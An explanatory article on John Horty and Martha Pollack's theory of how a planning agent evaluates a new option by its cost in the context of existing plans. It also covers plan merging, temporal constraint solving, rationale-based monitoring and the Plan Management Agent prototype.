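# John Horty and Martha Pollack on evaluating new options against existing plans

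## What problem were Horty and Pollack trying to solve?

Between 1998 and 2001, the philosopher John Horty and the computer scientist Martha Pollack developed a theory of how an artificial agent should evaluate a new option when it already has plans. An option is a possible goal or activity that the agent may adopt or decline. The theory belongs to both the study of rational choice and the study of planning in artificial intelligence. Its central idea is that the agent should consider how much the option adds to the cost of carrying out its existing plans, rather than what the option would cost on its own. For example, returning a library book in town takes little extra effort for someone who is already driving there, but requires a separate trip for someone who would otherwise stay at home.

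Horty is a professor of philosophy, and the University of Maryland's *John Horty* page lists his fields as artificial intelligence, decision theory, ethics and logic. Pollack worked in the University of Pittsburgh's computer science department for most of this period, then moved to the University of Michigan. Much later, she was president of Cornell University.

They first presented the theory in "Evaluating Options in a Context", a fourteen-page paper for a July 1998 conference on rationality and knowledge in Evanston, Illinois. Most of the other papers in the proceedings, which are listed in dblp's *7th TARK 1998*, are on the logic of knowledge, belief revision and games. Pollack and Horty (1999) wrote *There's More to Life Than Making Plans* for a wider audience. It is an informal survey for AI Magazine, based on a symposium talk, of everything an agent has to do with its plans besides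 making them. The long technical version of the theory, "Evaluating New Options in the Context of Existing Plans", appeared in the journal Artificial Intelligence in 2001. The US Air Force supported all three papers under a research contract. In *Agents for Dynamic Plan Management*, her final report on that contract, Pollack (2001) explained what the two of them had found missing in the existing theory of choice.

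### Two gaps in expected-utility choice

That theory tells an agent how to choose when it is unsure what will come of its acts. The slogan, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has it, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. For an act $a$ with possible outcomes $o_1, o_2, \ldots$, the expected utility is

$$EU(a) = \sum_i P(o_i \mid a)\, U(o_i)$$

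where $P(o_i \mid a)$ is the probability of the outcome if the agent performs the act, and $U(o_i)$ is a number for how good the outcome is. A gamble with a 30 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise nothing, scores 3 and so loses to a certain 4.

Pollack's first complaint is about $U$. Decision theorists treat the utility of each outcome as given, but someone designing an artificial agent usually can't. Suppose a user's software assistant has to judge whether a new task is worth taking on. Nobody has assigned the task a number, and how desirable it is depends on what doing it would involve. Pollack and Horty wanted to explain how the agent could find that out.

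Bratman, Israel and Pollack had made a similar point in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). They observed that decision theorists start from a list of competing alternatives, and that anyone who has such a list has already done a good deal of reasoning about which means lead to which ends. AI planning researchers, by contrast, had good methods for searching through possible actions to find a sequence that reaches a goal, but those methods generally took the goal for granted. An agent that has to decide for itself what to take on must be able to choose between alternatives and plan how to reach goals, and the two skills have to work together.

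The second complaint is that standard decision theory leaves out the time and computing power that deliberation takes. An idealised agent could work out, at every instant, which of its available courses of action has the highest expected utility. A real agent needs time for the calculation, and more time the more complicated it is. Bratman and colleagues pointed out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undercut the assumptions it is deliberating from. They found the same weakness in most AI planning systems of the day, which built a plan for a fixed starting state and depended on that state not changing before the plan was ready. Rao and Georgeff (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, a paper that goes back to the early 1990s, added that an agent may not even be able to list all its alternatives, let alone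 weigh them. An agent with limited time and computing power for deciding what to do is usually called a resource-bounded agent.

Neither complaint shows that the formula is wrong. Someone can believe that the best act is the one with the highest expected utility and still not know how to build a machine that finds it in time. Pollack said that decision theory offers a rich mathematical basis but falls short of what the designer of an artificial agent needs.

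She and Horty picked one manageable case from this large area. The agent knows the option's benefit but not the cost of carrying out the plan needed to get it, so it has to work out that cost and then compare the two. This is a considerable simplification, since it leaves out the probabilities in the formula and gives the agent the benefit, which is half of the utility. Pollack presented it as the case the two had studied "so far". It still contains the part that interested them, because an agent with other plans can't work out an option's cost from the option alone.

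### Intentions as partial plans

To deal with the limits on computing, Horty and Pollack adopted a framework from the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans, and argued that these plans shape an agent's later reasoning. This gave intentions a distinct role, whereas many philosophers had treated them as combinations of beliefs and desires. For example, someone who intends to see a film tonight has settled the matter, at least for now, and reasons from that decision, while someone who only wants to see it still has to weigh that desire against other considerations.

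Bratman and colleagues illustrated how plans help with the example of an agent who plans to attend a meeting. She no longer has to survey her whole situation to decide what to do at that hour. Instead, she can think about how to get to the meeting on time, ignore options that would keep her from getting there, and plan the rest of the day on the assumption that she will be there. Her commitment saves her some thinking, which is why a resource-bounded agent benefits from having commitments.

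For plans to reduce deliberation, they should meet three conditions. They should be consistent, meaning the agent could carry them all out together if her beliefs were true. She should fill them in as time passes, so that she has settled on the means before it is time to act (Bratman calls this means-end coherence). And they should be fairly stable, since a plan she reconsiders every few minutes spares her no deliberation.

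Plans should also be partial, because the agent's knowledge, like her computing power, is limited. She cannot foresee much about next month, so planning it in detail would mostly be wasted work. A plan can be partial in time, as when an agent has fixed what she will do in the morning and late afternoon but left the hours between them open. It can also be partial in structure, which matters more for what Horty and Pollack went on to do. In this case, the agent has decided on an end and left the means for later. For example, she may intend to buy a book at the bookshop without having chosen a route or a credit card to use.

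Structural partiality affects what counts as a conflict. Bratman and colleagues considered an agent who plans to spend all her cash at lunch. That plan is inconsistent with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan that leaves the payment method open, because she may still pay by card. An agent who leaves details open therefore keeps options that a more detailed plan would have ruled out.

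Some philosophers, including David Velleman and Michael Ridge, have objected to this starting point, arguing that intentions reduce to beliefs and desires after all. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, replies that this hardly matters for the design of an agent, and he seems right. Whatever human intentions turn out to be, a designer can have good reason to store commitments separately from desires, because the program does different things with them. Cariani does think that intentions focus thought less sharply than Bratman and his co-authors suggested. For example, people plan a bicycle route in case the weekend is dry and a museum visit in case it is wet, even when no imminent decision requires them to consider these options. He adds that intentions can still limit which possibilities people consider when they plan this way.

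### The architecture of 1988

Bratman's theory was about people. In their 1988 paper, Bratman, Pollack and David Israel, Pollack's colleague at the research institute SRI International, turned it into a high-level design for an artificial agent. Later writers call it IRMA, short for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. The agent stores four kinds of information: its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes, which are plans it knows how to carry out but has not necessarily adopted. It reasons in a cycle.

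The cycle begins with proposals from two components. The means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete the agent's partial plans. If the agent intends to read a certain book today, for example, the reasoner may propose borrowing it from the library or buying it. The reasoner can do this early, but it must do so once the agent is in danger of running out of time to decide how to carry out a plan. The opportunity analyzer makes proposals in response to changes in the environment. These may be ways to satisfy a desire or avoid an unexpected threat, and they need not serve anything the agent already intends.

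Each proposal then meets the compatibility filter, which checks it against the agent's current plans and removes it if the two conflict. The filter is meant to reduce deliberation, so it has to take less computing than deliberation would. Bratman and colleagues suggested testing only for kinds of conflict that a computer can detect quickly, such as an overlap in time and place with something the agent already plans to do. For an important class of cases, known algorithms could run such a check in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. They were also willing to accept a "leaky" filter, which lets some incompatible options through, or a "clogged" one, which blocks some compatible options, if that made it faster.

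An agent that discarded every option that conflicted with its plans would be stuck with plans it had made in ignorance. A second mechanism, the filter override, therefore operates alongside the compatibility filter and contains conditions under which an option deserves consideration despite the conflict. The paper's example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie assumes that a dead video display has a burned-out picture tube and brings a replacement, but on arrival discovers that somebody has turned the contrast down. Turning it up conflicts with Rosie's intention to fix the display by replacing the tube, so the compatibility filter would reject the idea. The override lets Rosie consider it anyway, and Rosie compares the two repairs and chooses to turn up the contrast. The override only triggers this comparison, and an agent may still decide to keep its old intention.

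The agent then deliberates over the options that passed the filter and any that the override reinstated, weighing them against one another where they compete. It forms a new intention, which joins its plans and helps to generate and filter the next round of proposals.

The case for this arrangement depends on deliberation taking a lot of time or computation. Pollack conceded in later work with Marc Ringuette that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is very simple. Cariani accepts this for highly constrained tasks but doubts that it holds in general. His examples are choosing when to change the subject of a conversation and planning how to finish a half-written script, where the possibilities are too open-ended for an agent to check them all.

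### The step that the later work fills in

The 1988 paper specified what enters deliberation and what leaves it, and said almost nothing about how the weighing goes. Its authors ended with a list of design problems peculiar to their architecture, among them how to check compatibility and how to override the filter. They put the weighing of conflicting options in a different group, as a problem that many architectures share, and left it there. (They left the contents of the override open too, and when an agent should reopen a commitment has since become a subject of its own.)

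Horty and Pollack were trying to work out how an agent should decide whether to adopt a new potential goal, given the plans it already has. The agent does this by assessing the goal's cost in context, which is how much the goal adds to the cost of carrying out those plans. In her report to the Air Force, Pollack called this task "deliberation".

Ordinary decision theory is not enough here, even though the filter has already cut the options down to a number that an agent can handle. Passing the filter shows only that an option is compatible with the agent's plans, and the cost of a compatible option can vary greatly with those plans. Suppose, in the lunch and book example, that the lunch costs 15 dollars and the bookshop takes 2 dollars off for customers who pay in cash. The lunch passes the filter because the agent can still buy the book with a card. But it uses up her cash, so she loses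 the discount and the lunch really costs her 17 dollars. If she values it at 16, she should decline, though an agent with no book to buy should accept. Existing plans can also lower the cost of an option. If the restaurant is next door to the bookshop, she saves the fare that a separate trip to lunch would have cost.

The lunch is compatible with everything the agent has decided. She had not settled how to pay for the book, and the lunch only rules out the cheaper of two ways to complete her plan. She would miss this extra expense if she evaluated the lunch by itself or only checked whether it was compatible with her plans. She has to consider how she would complete her partial plans both with and without the option.

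Background plans are the commitments already in place when an option comes up. In the 1988 design, they give the agent problems to solve and screen out conflicting proposals. For Horty and Pollack, they also help determine the cost of the options that pass this screen. This connects the two complaints about decision theory, since the agent must consult the same plans that limit how much it has to think about to work out what an option is worth. It also explains why, by Pollack's account, she and Horty represented both the background plans and the new options in the standard notations of AI planning. A program that can construct plans could then also use them to work out costs.

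## How is the cost of a new option worked out?

Pollack explained the idea with the example of a trip to the airport. An agent has a plane to catch tomorrow afternoon and has not yet decided whether to take the shuttle van or a taxi. Someone then invites her to a lunchtime meeting. If the meeting is at her office and likely to run late, she may miss the van and have to pay for the taxi. If it is at an airport hotel, she might reasonably attend even if she would not have made a special trip for it, because she is going that way anyway.

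Pollack gave the example without prices, so the numbers here are illustrative. Counting only the journey out, the van costs 20 and the taxi 45. Attending either meeting costs 5 on top of any travel, and the meeting is worth 15 to her wherever it takes place.

Write $c(X)$ for the cost of the cheapest way of doing everything in $X$, $B$ for the background plans and $o$ for the option. The cost in isolation is $c(\{o\})$, which is what the option would cost an agent with no other plans. The cost in context is

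$$c(o \mid B) = c(B \cup \{o\}) - c(B)$$

or the cheapest way of doing everything minus the cheapest way of doing the background plans alone. The agent should take the option if its benefit is greater than this difference.

| | Meeting at the office | Meeting at the hotel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost in isolation | 5 | 20 + 5 = 25 |
| Cheapest way of doing everything | 45 + 5 = 50 | 20 + 5 = 25 |
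| Cheapest way of catching the plane alone | 20 | 20 |
| Cost in context | 30 | 5 |
| Decision using cost in isolation | accept | decline |
| Decision using cost in context | decline | accept |

Taking her existing plan into account reverses both decisions. The office meeting is no longer a bargain, because she would have to pay 25 extra for the taxi. The hotel meeting is now affordable, since she is already paying for the van.

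The result for the office meeting depends on her not having chosen her transport yet. If she had already settled on the taxi, her background plans would cost 45 without the meeting and 50 with it, so the meeting would add only 5 and she should go. If she had settled on the van, the meeting would conflict with her plans, and the compatibility filter would normally reject it before she considered its cost. The calculation measures only how much an option adds to the cost of the plans she already has, not whether choosing the taxi was sensible.

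On this definition, the cost in context is never negative, because every way of carrying out the new option together with the background plans is also a way of carrying out the background plans. It has no upper limit, however. An option with a low cost on its own can have a very high cost in context if it rules out the only low-cost way of doing something else.

### Marginal cost before Horty and Pollack

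Sandholm (1993) had already used the same subtraction to decide which deliveries a haulage company should take on. In his system, each dispatch centre plans routes for its own deliveries and can then offer some of them to other companies' centres, naming the most it will pay. A centre that receives an offer compares the cost of its best routes with and without the extra deliveries, and bids if the difference is less than the price on offer. Sandholm called this difference the marginal cost, and Vidal gives the same formula in the lecture slides *Contract Net Task Allocation*.

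Sandholm found that his centres' deliveries could make one another cheaper or more expensive, as the flight does to the two meetings. But the background in his system is always a set of deliveries. Horty and Pollack wanted to handle any commitments a planning program can represent, including ones the agent has only partly worked out. Cariani notes that Horty and Pollack modelled options by the states of affairs those options bring about, connected by causal links that specify preconditions and consequences. A program can use this information to look for ways one plan helps or hinders another.

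Sandholm also pointed out that the marginal cost of several tasks together is not, in general, the sum of their separate marginal costs. Suppose the agent has no plane to catch, and there are two meetings at the airport hotel, each worth 18. Either one alone costs 25, so she declines it. Both together cost only 30, because one van ride covers both, and they are worth 36. An agent who considers options one at a time will turn down both and miss a gain of 6. Sandholm's remedy was to let the centres group deliveries and negotiate over each group as a unit, though he called the choice of groups a complex problem. An agent evaluating options against her plans has the same difficulty, since she can't try every combination of options.

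### When one step can replace several

The hotel meeting is cheap because of plan merging. If the agent planned the meeting and the flight separately, she would have two van rides to the airport, costing 40 in all. A single ride at noon can replace them. Yang (1997), in *Plan Merging*, described how dividing a problem into parts makes planning more efficient, but a planner that solves the parts separately can include redundant steps. An agent with a new option is often in this position, since she made her background plans before she heard of it.

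A program needs an exact test for when it may replace one set of steps with another. Horty and Pollack relied on a definition by Qiang Yang, according to Cox and Durfee (2002), in *Discovering and Exploiting Synergy Between Hierarchical Planning Agents*. A step $\mu$ can replace a set of steps $\Sigma$ if it meets three conditions:

$$\text{pre}(\mu) \subseteq \text{pre}(\Sigma), \qquad \text{post}(\Sigma) \subseteq \text{post}(\mu), \qquad \text{cost}(\mu) < \text{cost}(\Sigma)$$

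Here "pre" means a step's preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and "post" means its effects. So the replacement must require nothing that the old steps didn't, achieve at least everything they did, and cost less.

The condition on effects protects the rest of the plan. Suppose the agent needs to take a suit on her trip, and the dry cleaner won't have it ready until two o'clock. An afternoon ride would get her to the airport with the suit, but the noon ride would get her there without it, so the noon ride can't replace the two separate rides even though it is cheaper. The condition on preconditions keeps the agent from adding a step that depends on something nobody has arranged.

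Yang, Nau and Hendler (1992), in *Merging Separately Generated Plans with Restricted Interactions*, used a slightly looser test, which required a merged action to achieve the *useful* effects of the actions it replaces and to leave the plan correct. In their example, John lives one mile from a bakery and one mile from a dairy, and the two shops are 1.5 miles apart. Separate trips for bread and milk total 4 miles, but if he goes straight from the dairy to the bakery, he drives only 3.5. He doesn't return home between the shops, but nothing he has to do requires him to be there. If he is already going out for milk, getting bread adds 1.5 miles, compared with 2 miles for a separate trip.

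### The difficulty of finding the cheapest plan

The formula uses the lowest total cost of doing everything, so finding a few savings isn't enough. That minimum is hard to calculate because one merge can rule out another. John can combine the drive home from the dairy with the drive out to the bakery, or the drive home from the bakery with the drive out to the dairy, depending on which shop he visits first, but he can't do both. With two shops it makes no difference which he chooses, but in a long list of errands an early choice can block a much larger saving later.

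Yang and colleagues proved that finding the lowest-cost merged plan is NP-hard in general, even when the planner has just one plan for each goal. In practice, the running time of known exact methods can grow very quickly as the plans get longer. *Theory and algorithms for plan merging* (1992) relates the task to the well-studied shortest common supersequence problem, which is to find the shortest sequence that contains several given sequences, each in its original order. For example, if one plan consists of step A and then step B, and another of B and then A, the shortest combined sequence has three steps, such as A, B, A, because the plans can share A or B but not both.

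Merging plans is easier when combining some actions doesn't prevent the planner from combining others. In a machine shop, two drilling operations of the same diameter can share the work of mounting the cutting tool. Drilling usually comes before boring, so combining the drilling operations doesn't prevent the planner from combining the boring operations. Yang and colleagues showed that when the possible merges fall into groups that never block one another, a planner with one plan per goal can find the lowest-cost result in time that grows with the cube of the number of actions. For less orderly problems, Foulser, Li and Yang (1991), in *A Quantitative Theory for Plan Merging*, found approximation methods that were efficient and worked well on large plans. Trading quality for computing time has remained useful. Marcon dos Santos and Adams (2020), in *Optimal Temporal Plan Merging*, proved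 that their algorithm for combining several agents' plans is optimal, and also gave it a setting that relaxes the search.

The planner has still more to consider when it can reach a goal in several ways. Yang and colleagues gave the example of an aircraft that can drop food by parachute but must land to deliver a piece of equipment to the same place. Suppose a parachute flight costs 10 and a flight that lands costs 14. The parachute is the cheaper way to deliver the food alone, but one landing can deliver both the food and the equipment, so adding the equipment raises the total cost by only 4. A planner that kept the cheapest plan for the food and added the cheapest plan for the equipment would put the extra cost at 14.

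The office meeting has the same feature, since attending it rules out the cheapest way to the airport. To get the cost in context right, the agent has to reconsider how she would complete her background plans, rather than just look for savings between two finished plans. The cheapest way of doing the background plans alone is the same for every option she considers, so she can work it out once and reuse the answer until her plans change.

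### Deciding before the plans are complete

An agent often doesn't need the exact cost of a new option, because a range can be enough to decide. Suppose she has worked out that the cheapest way of carrying out her background plans will cost between 20 and 25, and that the cheapest way of carrying out both those plans and the option will cost between 45 and 55. The option adds at least $45 - 25 = 20$ and at most $55 - 20 = 35$. If it is worth 15 to her, she should decline it, and if it is worth 40, she should accept it.

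If the option is worth 30, she has more work to do, though perhaps not much. Suppose she finds a way to do everything for 48. The background plans cost at least 20, so the option adds at most 28, and she can accept it without finding the cheapest version of either plan. To justify declining it, she would have to show that every way of doing everything is expensive, not just find one that is.

The bounds are computed from the partial plans, using a method that Cox and Durfee took from Clement, a researcher on hierarchical planning. When the agent can choose between several ways of doing something, the range runs from the lowest possible cost among them to the highest. When she has to do several things, she adds up their lowest costs to get the bottom of the range and their highest costs to get the top. The trip to the airport has a range of 20 to 45, and adding an unrelated errand costing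 5 would raise this to 25 to 50.

The top of each range is what an agent might spend if she chose badly, but the formula assumes that she chooses well, so a good complete plan usually gives her a tighter upper bound. Merging causes a more serious problem at the bottom of the range. The lowest cost is 20 for the flight plan and 25 for the hotel meeting, but the agent can do both for 25 instead of 45. The sum of the separate lowest costs is therefore a safe lower bound only if she has ruled out merging or subtracted the most it could save.

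Pollack wrote in a report to the Air Force that she and Horty had developed an anytime algorithm for evaluating options in context, but the report does not set out the algorithm's steps. An anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped, and a better one the longer it runs. Narrowing the bounds is one way to get this behaviour, because the agent has a range from the start and can act on it if time runs out.

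The range also helps her decide how long to keep thinking. In the example where the option is worth 30 and adds between 20 and 35 in cost, she would lose at most 5 by accepting at once, but could miss a gain of 10 by declining. She might therefore accept unless she finds a reason not to. Further thought could save her at most 5, so it isn't worthwhile if the thinking would cost more than that.

Sandholm's dispatch centres also had to bid without knowing which deliveries they would soon have to make, because a centre could have several bids pending. He gave a lower bound on the added cost, for the most favourable combination of pending bids, and an upper bound for the least favourable. A centre could bid opportunistically at the lower bound or safely at the upper bound. But the number of combinations doubles with each pending bid, and finding the best routes for even one set of deliveries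 took exponential time. Sandholm therefore used approximate routes and assumed that the centre would win none of its pending bids. He acknowledged that a centre using this strategy would sometimes agree to unprofitable contracts.

Horty and Pollack's agent can underestimate the cost of a new option if a background plan falls through. The hotel meeting costs 5 if she flies, but 25 if the airline cancels the flight and she has promised to attend regardless. If she flies with probability $p$, the expected cost is $25 - 20p$, so a meeting worth 15 is a good choice only if she is more than 50 per cent likely to fly. She avoids this calculation by treating the flight as settled, which is reasonable for most flights but less so for a plan she may well abandon.

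### When the benefit depends on other plans

So far the benefit has stayed fixed while the cost has varied with the agent's plans. Horty and Pollack assumed this to concentrate on cost, but other plans can change benefits too. Suppose an agent has packed an umbrella for a trip and passes a shop selling another for 3. An umbrella is worth 10 to someone without one. If she compares 10 with 3, she will buy it, although a second umbrella will hardly keep her any drier. Her mistake is to use the benefit in isolation, ignoring the umbrella she packed, even though she has the right cost in context.

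Existing plans can also raise an option's benefit. A guidebook to Lisbon may be worth little to someone who doesn't intend to go there, and a lot to someone with a ticket. The obvious correction is to apply the same subtraction to benefits, by asking how much better off the agent would be with both the option and her existing plans than with those plans alone. For the second umbrella the difference is close to zero, so she doesn't buy it.

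In some cases this correction is still not enough, because the benefit depends on how the agent carries out the plan. The philosopher John Pollock gave an example in *Evaluative Cognition*. Someone wants a dish of vanilla ice cream, and a friend offers him one if he first eats a dill pickle. Eating the pickle gets him the ice cream but makes it much less enjoyable. No fixed value for "having ice cream" would be right for every plan that leads to it.

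To deal with such cases, the agent can give each complete plan $p$ a value $v(p)$ and compare the best plan that includes the option with the best plan that leaves it out:

$$\max_{p \,\in\, \text{with } o} [v(p) - \text{cost}(p)] \;-\; \max_{p \,\in\, \text{without } o} [v(p) - \text{cost}(p)]$$

In both cases, $p$ must carry out the background plans. If the option always adds the same benefit $b$ and the value of the background plans never changes, this expression reduces to the simpler calculation, $b$ minus the difference between the two minimum costs.

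The general version requires much more of the agent. She can no longer find the lowest-cost plan and compare its cost with a known benefit, because a higher-cost plan may be good enough to justify the difference. She also has to know how good each plan would be. Cariani points out that we can't generally assume an agent knows an option's overall desirability without any computation. Even with a fixed utility for each goal, choosing goals and plans together is hard. *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* proves that finding the plan with the greatest difference between utility and cost remains hard under a finer measure of complexity, even when all the costs and utilities are positive whole numbers. By the same measure, finding a lowest-cost plan with positive whole-number costs is no harder than finding a shortest one.

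Horty and Pollack's assumption fits best when someone else sets the benefit. A dispatch centre in Sandholm's system receives an agreed price for a delivery, whatever else its lorries are carrying that day, so only the cost depends on its other work. The assumption fits less well when an agent chooses things for its own use, or for a user whose needs overlap, as with the umbrellas.

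## What else must an agent do with its plans?

Evaluating new options is only part of what an agent has to do with its plans. In *There's More to Life Than Making Plans*, Pollack and Horty started from the assumptions behind most earlier research on plan generation. That research assumed that the agent knows everything relevant, and that its actions take no time and always have the expected effect. It also assumed that the agent's goals are fixed, that it either achieves them completely or fails, and that the world around it stays the same.

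An agent in that world has little to do with a finished plan except carry it out. No new goals arise, so it has no options to evaluate, and no outside events, such as a cancelled flight, disrupt its plan, so it has nothing to watch for. By the late 1990s, researchers had built planners that dropped some of these assumptions. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, listed planners for agents that don't know everything, for actions with uncertain results and for goals that an agent can partly achieve. They found less work on worlds that change while the agent is still planning. Pollack and Horty argued that an agent in such a world also has to manage the plans it already has, so better planners would not be enough, even if they could handle uncertainty.

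An agent in a complex and uncertain world has to manage its plans because, as Pollack pointed out, there are far too many possible events to plan for them all. In a small world with fixed goals, a good enough planner could work out in advance what to do in every situation and would have nothing left to manage.

### The six tasks

Pollack and Horty divided plan management into six tasks. Commitment management is deciding which plans to adopt, keep or give up. The traveller with a plane to catch faces such a decision if she has promised to review a paper during the flight and her boss asks her to prepare a talk instead. Environment monitoring is keeping track of changes that affect her plans. She should check whether the flight is on time, but she can ignore most other news from the airport.

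Alternative assessment means working out how good the available choices are. Evaluating a new option fits most naturally here, and the agent uses the result in commitment management. For example, she works out what the hotel meeting would add to her costs, then decides whether to commit to it. Plan elaboration means filling in what a partial plan leaves open, such as whether to take the van or a taxi.

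Metalevel control is deciding what to think about, when, and for how long. Spending an hour comparing taxi firms to save a little money is probably a waste. The last task is coordination with other agents. If an agent wants to share a taxi with a colleague, they have to agree on a time, and each then depends on the other to turn up.

The tasks overlap a good deal. The traveller can't assess the office meeting without considering how she would elaborate her plan to reach the airport, and she has to decide how much effort to put into the assessment. Pollack gave a military example: a commander's software assistant has to decide whether to complete a transport plan now or wait for news of the weather at an airport. Completing the plan is elaboration, and deciding when to complete it is metalevel control.

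### Checking whether plans are compatible

An agent can't work out the cost of carrying out an option together with its existing plans if there is no way to do both. Qiang Yang had already written a procedure, COMBINE, for checking whether two plans can be carried out together. As Pollack described it, COMBINE lists the threats between the plans, which are places where a step in one could undo something the other needs. It then searches for a set of remedies, such as doing one step before another, that deals with all the threats.

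Yang's plans could specify the order of steps but not their times. Pollack's group needed to handle a step that happens at 2 o'clock on Wednesday, or one that takes between one and two hours at some point that afternoon. They turned plans into constraints on the times of events. The simplest kind limits the gap between two events:

$$l \le t_j - t_i \le u$$

where $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the times of the events, and $l$ and $u$ are the shortest and longest gaps allowed. A computer can check a set of these constraints in polynomial time. But to express that activities $A$ and $B$ must not overlap, the program needs a choice between two constraints:

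$$\text{end}(A) \le \text{start}(B) \quad \text{or} \quad \text{end}(B) \le \text{start}(A)$$

Problems that include such choices are called disjunctive temporal problems, and they are NP-hard. With 20 pairs of activities that mustn't overlap, there are about a million combinations of choices.

Suppose a lecturer has agreed to a one-hour meeting that can start at any time from 2 to 4 o'clock, and a student asks her for a two-hour laboratory session between 2 and 5. She can do both only if the meeting starts at exactly 2 or exactly 4. If a program told her only that the plans were compatible, she might schedule the meeting for 3 and leave no room for the session. The group's algorithms therefore also produced any extra constraints needed to keep the plans consistent. Pollack called these "forced constraints", and the agent can adopt them along with the new plan. Forced constraints can also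 affect the new plan's cost in context. If the lecturer can't meet at 2, and starting the meeting at 4 means missing a cheap train home, the higher fare is part of what the session costs her.

The group's solver for disjunctive temporal problems, Epilitis, was about a hundred times faster than the best previous one. Pollack compared it with an earlier algorithm, TSAT, in *Increasing the Efficiency, Functionality, and Scope of Plan Management Agents* (2004). Epilitis combined several known techniques with no-good learning, in which the program records combinations of choices that can't work and avoids trying them again. This was especially useful for merging plans. Epilitis also did particularly well on problems in the range where solving times rise most steeply. The speed-up makes larger sets of plans manageable, but the underlying problem is still NP-hard.

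Conditional branches also make conflicts harder to find, because a program has to check combinations of conditions. Suppose an agent plans to drive to a meeting if the airline cancels her flight, and has promised to lend her car to a neighbour if it rains. These plans conflict only if the flight is cancelled and it rains. Tsamardinos, Pollack and Horty presented a three-phase method for such plans in 2000. It finds the conflicts using a network of times and conditions, uses Yang's approach to propose a way of resolving them, and then checks against the network that the proposal respects all the time limits. The general problem is intractable, though Pollack's group identified an easier class of problems that corresponds to conditional plans.

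It also matters when the agent finds out which branch she is on. Suppose she must leave home at 9 o'clock if her flight goes from one airport, and at 11 if it goes from another. Each case has a workable schedule, but if the airline won't announce the airport until 10, she can't be sure of following the right one. Pollack's group called a plan like this weakly consistent. It would be dynamically consistent if the announcement always came early enough for her to act on it, and strongly consistent if a single schedule worked for both airports. Pollack considered dynamic consistency the most important for practical systems, and her group showed how to test for it by solving a disjunctive temporal problem, so Epilitis could help here too.

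### Choosing which failures to plan for

Earlier programs for making conditional plans generally tried to cover every contingency, which is feasible only in small, static worlds. Pollack and her student Nilufer Onder instead had the planner choose contingencies according to the expected loss from not planning for them. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the airport van won't come, and missing the flight would cost the traveller 400. The expected loss is 20. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the hotel café is closed, and that would cost her 10, the expected loss is only 3. She should plan for the van not coming first, although the café is more likely to be closed.

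The planner looks for places where a plan relies on a particular outcome of an action whose outcome is uncertain. It treats these as flaws, alongside the ordinary gaps and conflicts that a planner has to repair, so its usual search strategy can determine which to deal with and when. There are three kinds of repair. The traveller could plan to call a taxi if the van hasn't come by noon (a corrective repair), phone the day before to confirm her booking (a preventive one), or replace the van with a taxi from the outset.

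The planner can also compare a plan that involves checking the situation with one that works regardless. If finding out whether it will rain is more trouble than carrying an umbrella, the traveller should just pack the umbrella. When two branches of a plan end in the same steps, the planner can work those steps out once and use them in both. For instance, checking in at the airport is the same whether the traveller arrives by van or taxi.

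### Monitoring the reasons for a plan

Things the agent hasn't planned for can still happen, so it has to monitor the world without trying to watch everything. Veloso and her co-authors proposed that it watch the facts its planning decisions were based on. They called this rationale-based monitoring and built it into Prodigy, an existing planning program.

Some of these facts support the current plan. If the plan involves landing a helicopter in Pittsburgh, the planner should watch for fog there. But Veloso and colleagues also had the planner monitor facts that had led it to reject other plans. If it would have preferred to land in Washington but the weather there was bad, it should watch for that weather to clear. An agent that monitored only its current plan would miss the improvement, since nothing would have gone wrong in Pittsburgh.

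When a relevant fact changes, the planner may add to its plan, cut something from it or jump to an alternative. If the plan is to load every package in Pittsburgh onto a truck and another package arrives, the planner adds a step to load it. If someone removes a package, the planner can cut the step for loading it. If the weather clears in Washington, the planner can return to the earlier choice of where to land.

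The authors tested the idea in preliminary experiments. In an artificial problem, they varied the length of the original solution from 1 to 30 steps and changed the world during planning so that a shorter solution became available. With monitoring, the planner noticed the change and finished sooner. It saved less time when the change came after 20 planning steps than after 10, because it had already done more of the work. In another test, they removed a condition that the plan needed and the planner could not restore. The planner produced a faulty plan without monitoring and a correct one with it.

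These experiments show that the method can work, but Veloso and colleagues chose changes that mattered to the plan, so the results don't show how often the planner would get useful alerts in a world full of irrelevant changes. Monitoring added little overhead in these simple tests, though the researchers expected it might add more with many facts to watch. They also left open how the planner should decide whether to act on an alert.

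Rationale-based monitoring could be useful for evaluating options too. An agent can reuse the cost of its background plans only while the facts behind that cost remain true. If the traveller's van company raises its fare from 20 to 40, her old figure for getting to the airport is wrong even though she hasn't changed her plans. The version in Prodigy couldn't have corrected it, because it did not yet account for differences in the cost of actions.

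### The Plan Management Agent

Pollack's group built a prototype, the Plan Management Agent (PMA), to combine these methods. It was a software assistant for an academic, with stored procedures for activities such as teaching courses, attending meetings and overseeing the editing of papers. Commercial calendar programs of the time stored an appointment as a block of time marked free or busy, with a label that only the user could understand. PMA stored the steps of an activity and the relations between them. Workflow software, which passes documents and tasks around an organisation, already did this but had limited ability to replan or compare different ways of doing a task.

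In her final report, Pollack illustrated PMA with a medical example, although the procedures her group had entered were academic. A doctor or nurse enters a patient's need for a diagnostic test. PMA looks up the procedure and adds its steps to the schedule, including booking the test, getting background information and reminding the patient 48 hours beforehand. The user doesn't have to give a date yet. When she later enters 15 December, PMA schedules the reminder for 13 December. If the test is too close to another that might interfere with it, PMA points out the conflict and suggests a different schedule. It may also suggest booking an operating room early, because the schedule would be hard to adjust if none were free later.

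The group had implemented most of this by the end of the project:

| Capability | Implemented by the end of the project? |
| --- | --- |
| Committing to a whole activity with its steps | Yes |
| Leaving the time or method open | Yes |
| Updating related steps when the user settles a detail | Yes |
| Checking consistency and suggesting ways to resolve conflicts | Yes |
| Assessing cost in context | Yes |
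| Monitoring activities and reminding the user of deadlines | No |
| Judging how tight the schedule is and suggesting early action | No |

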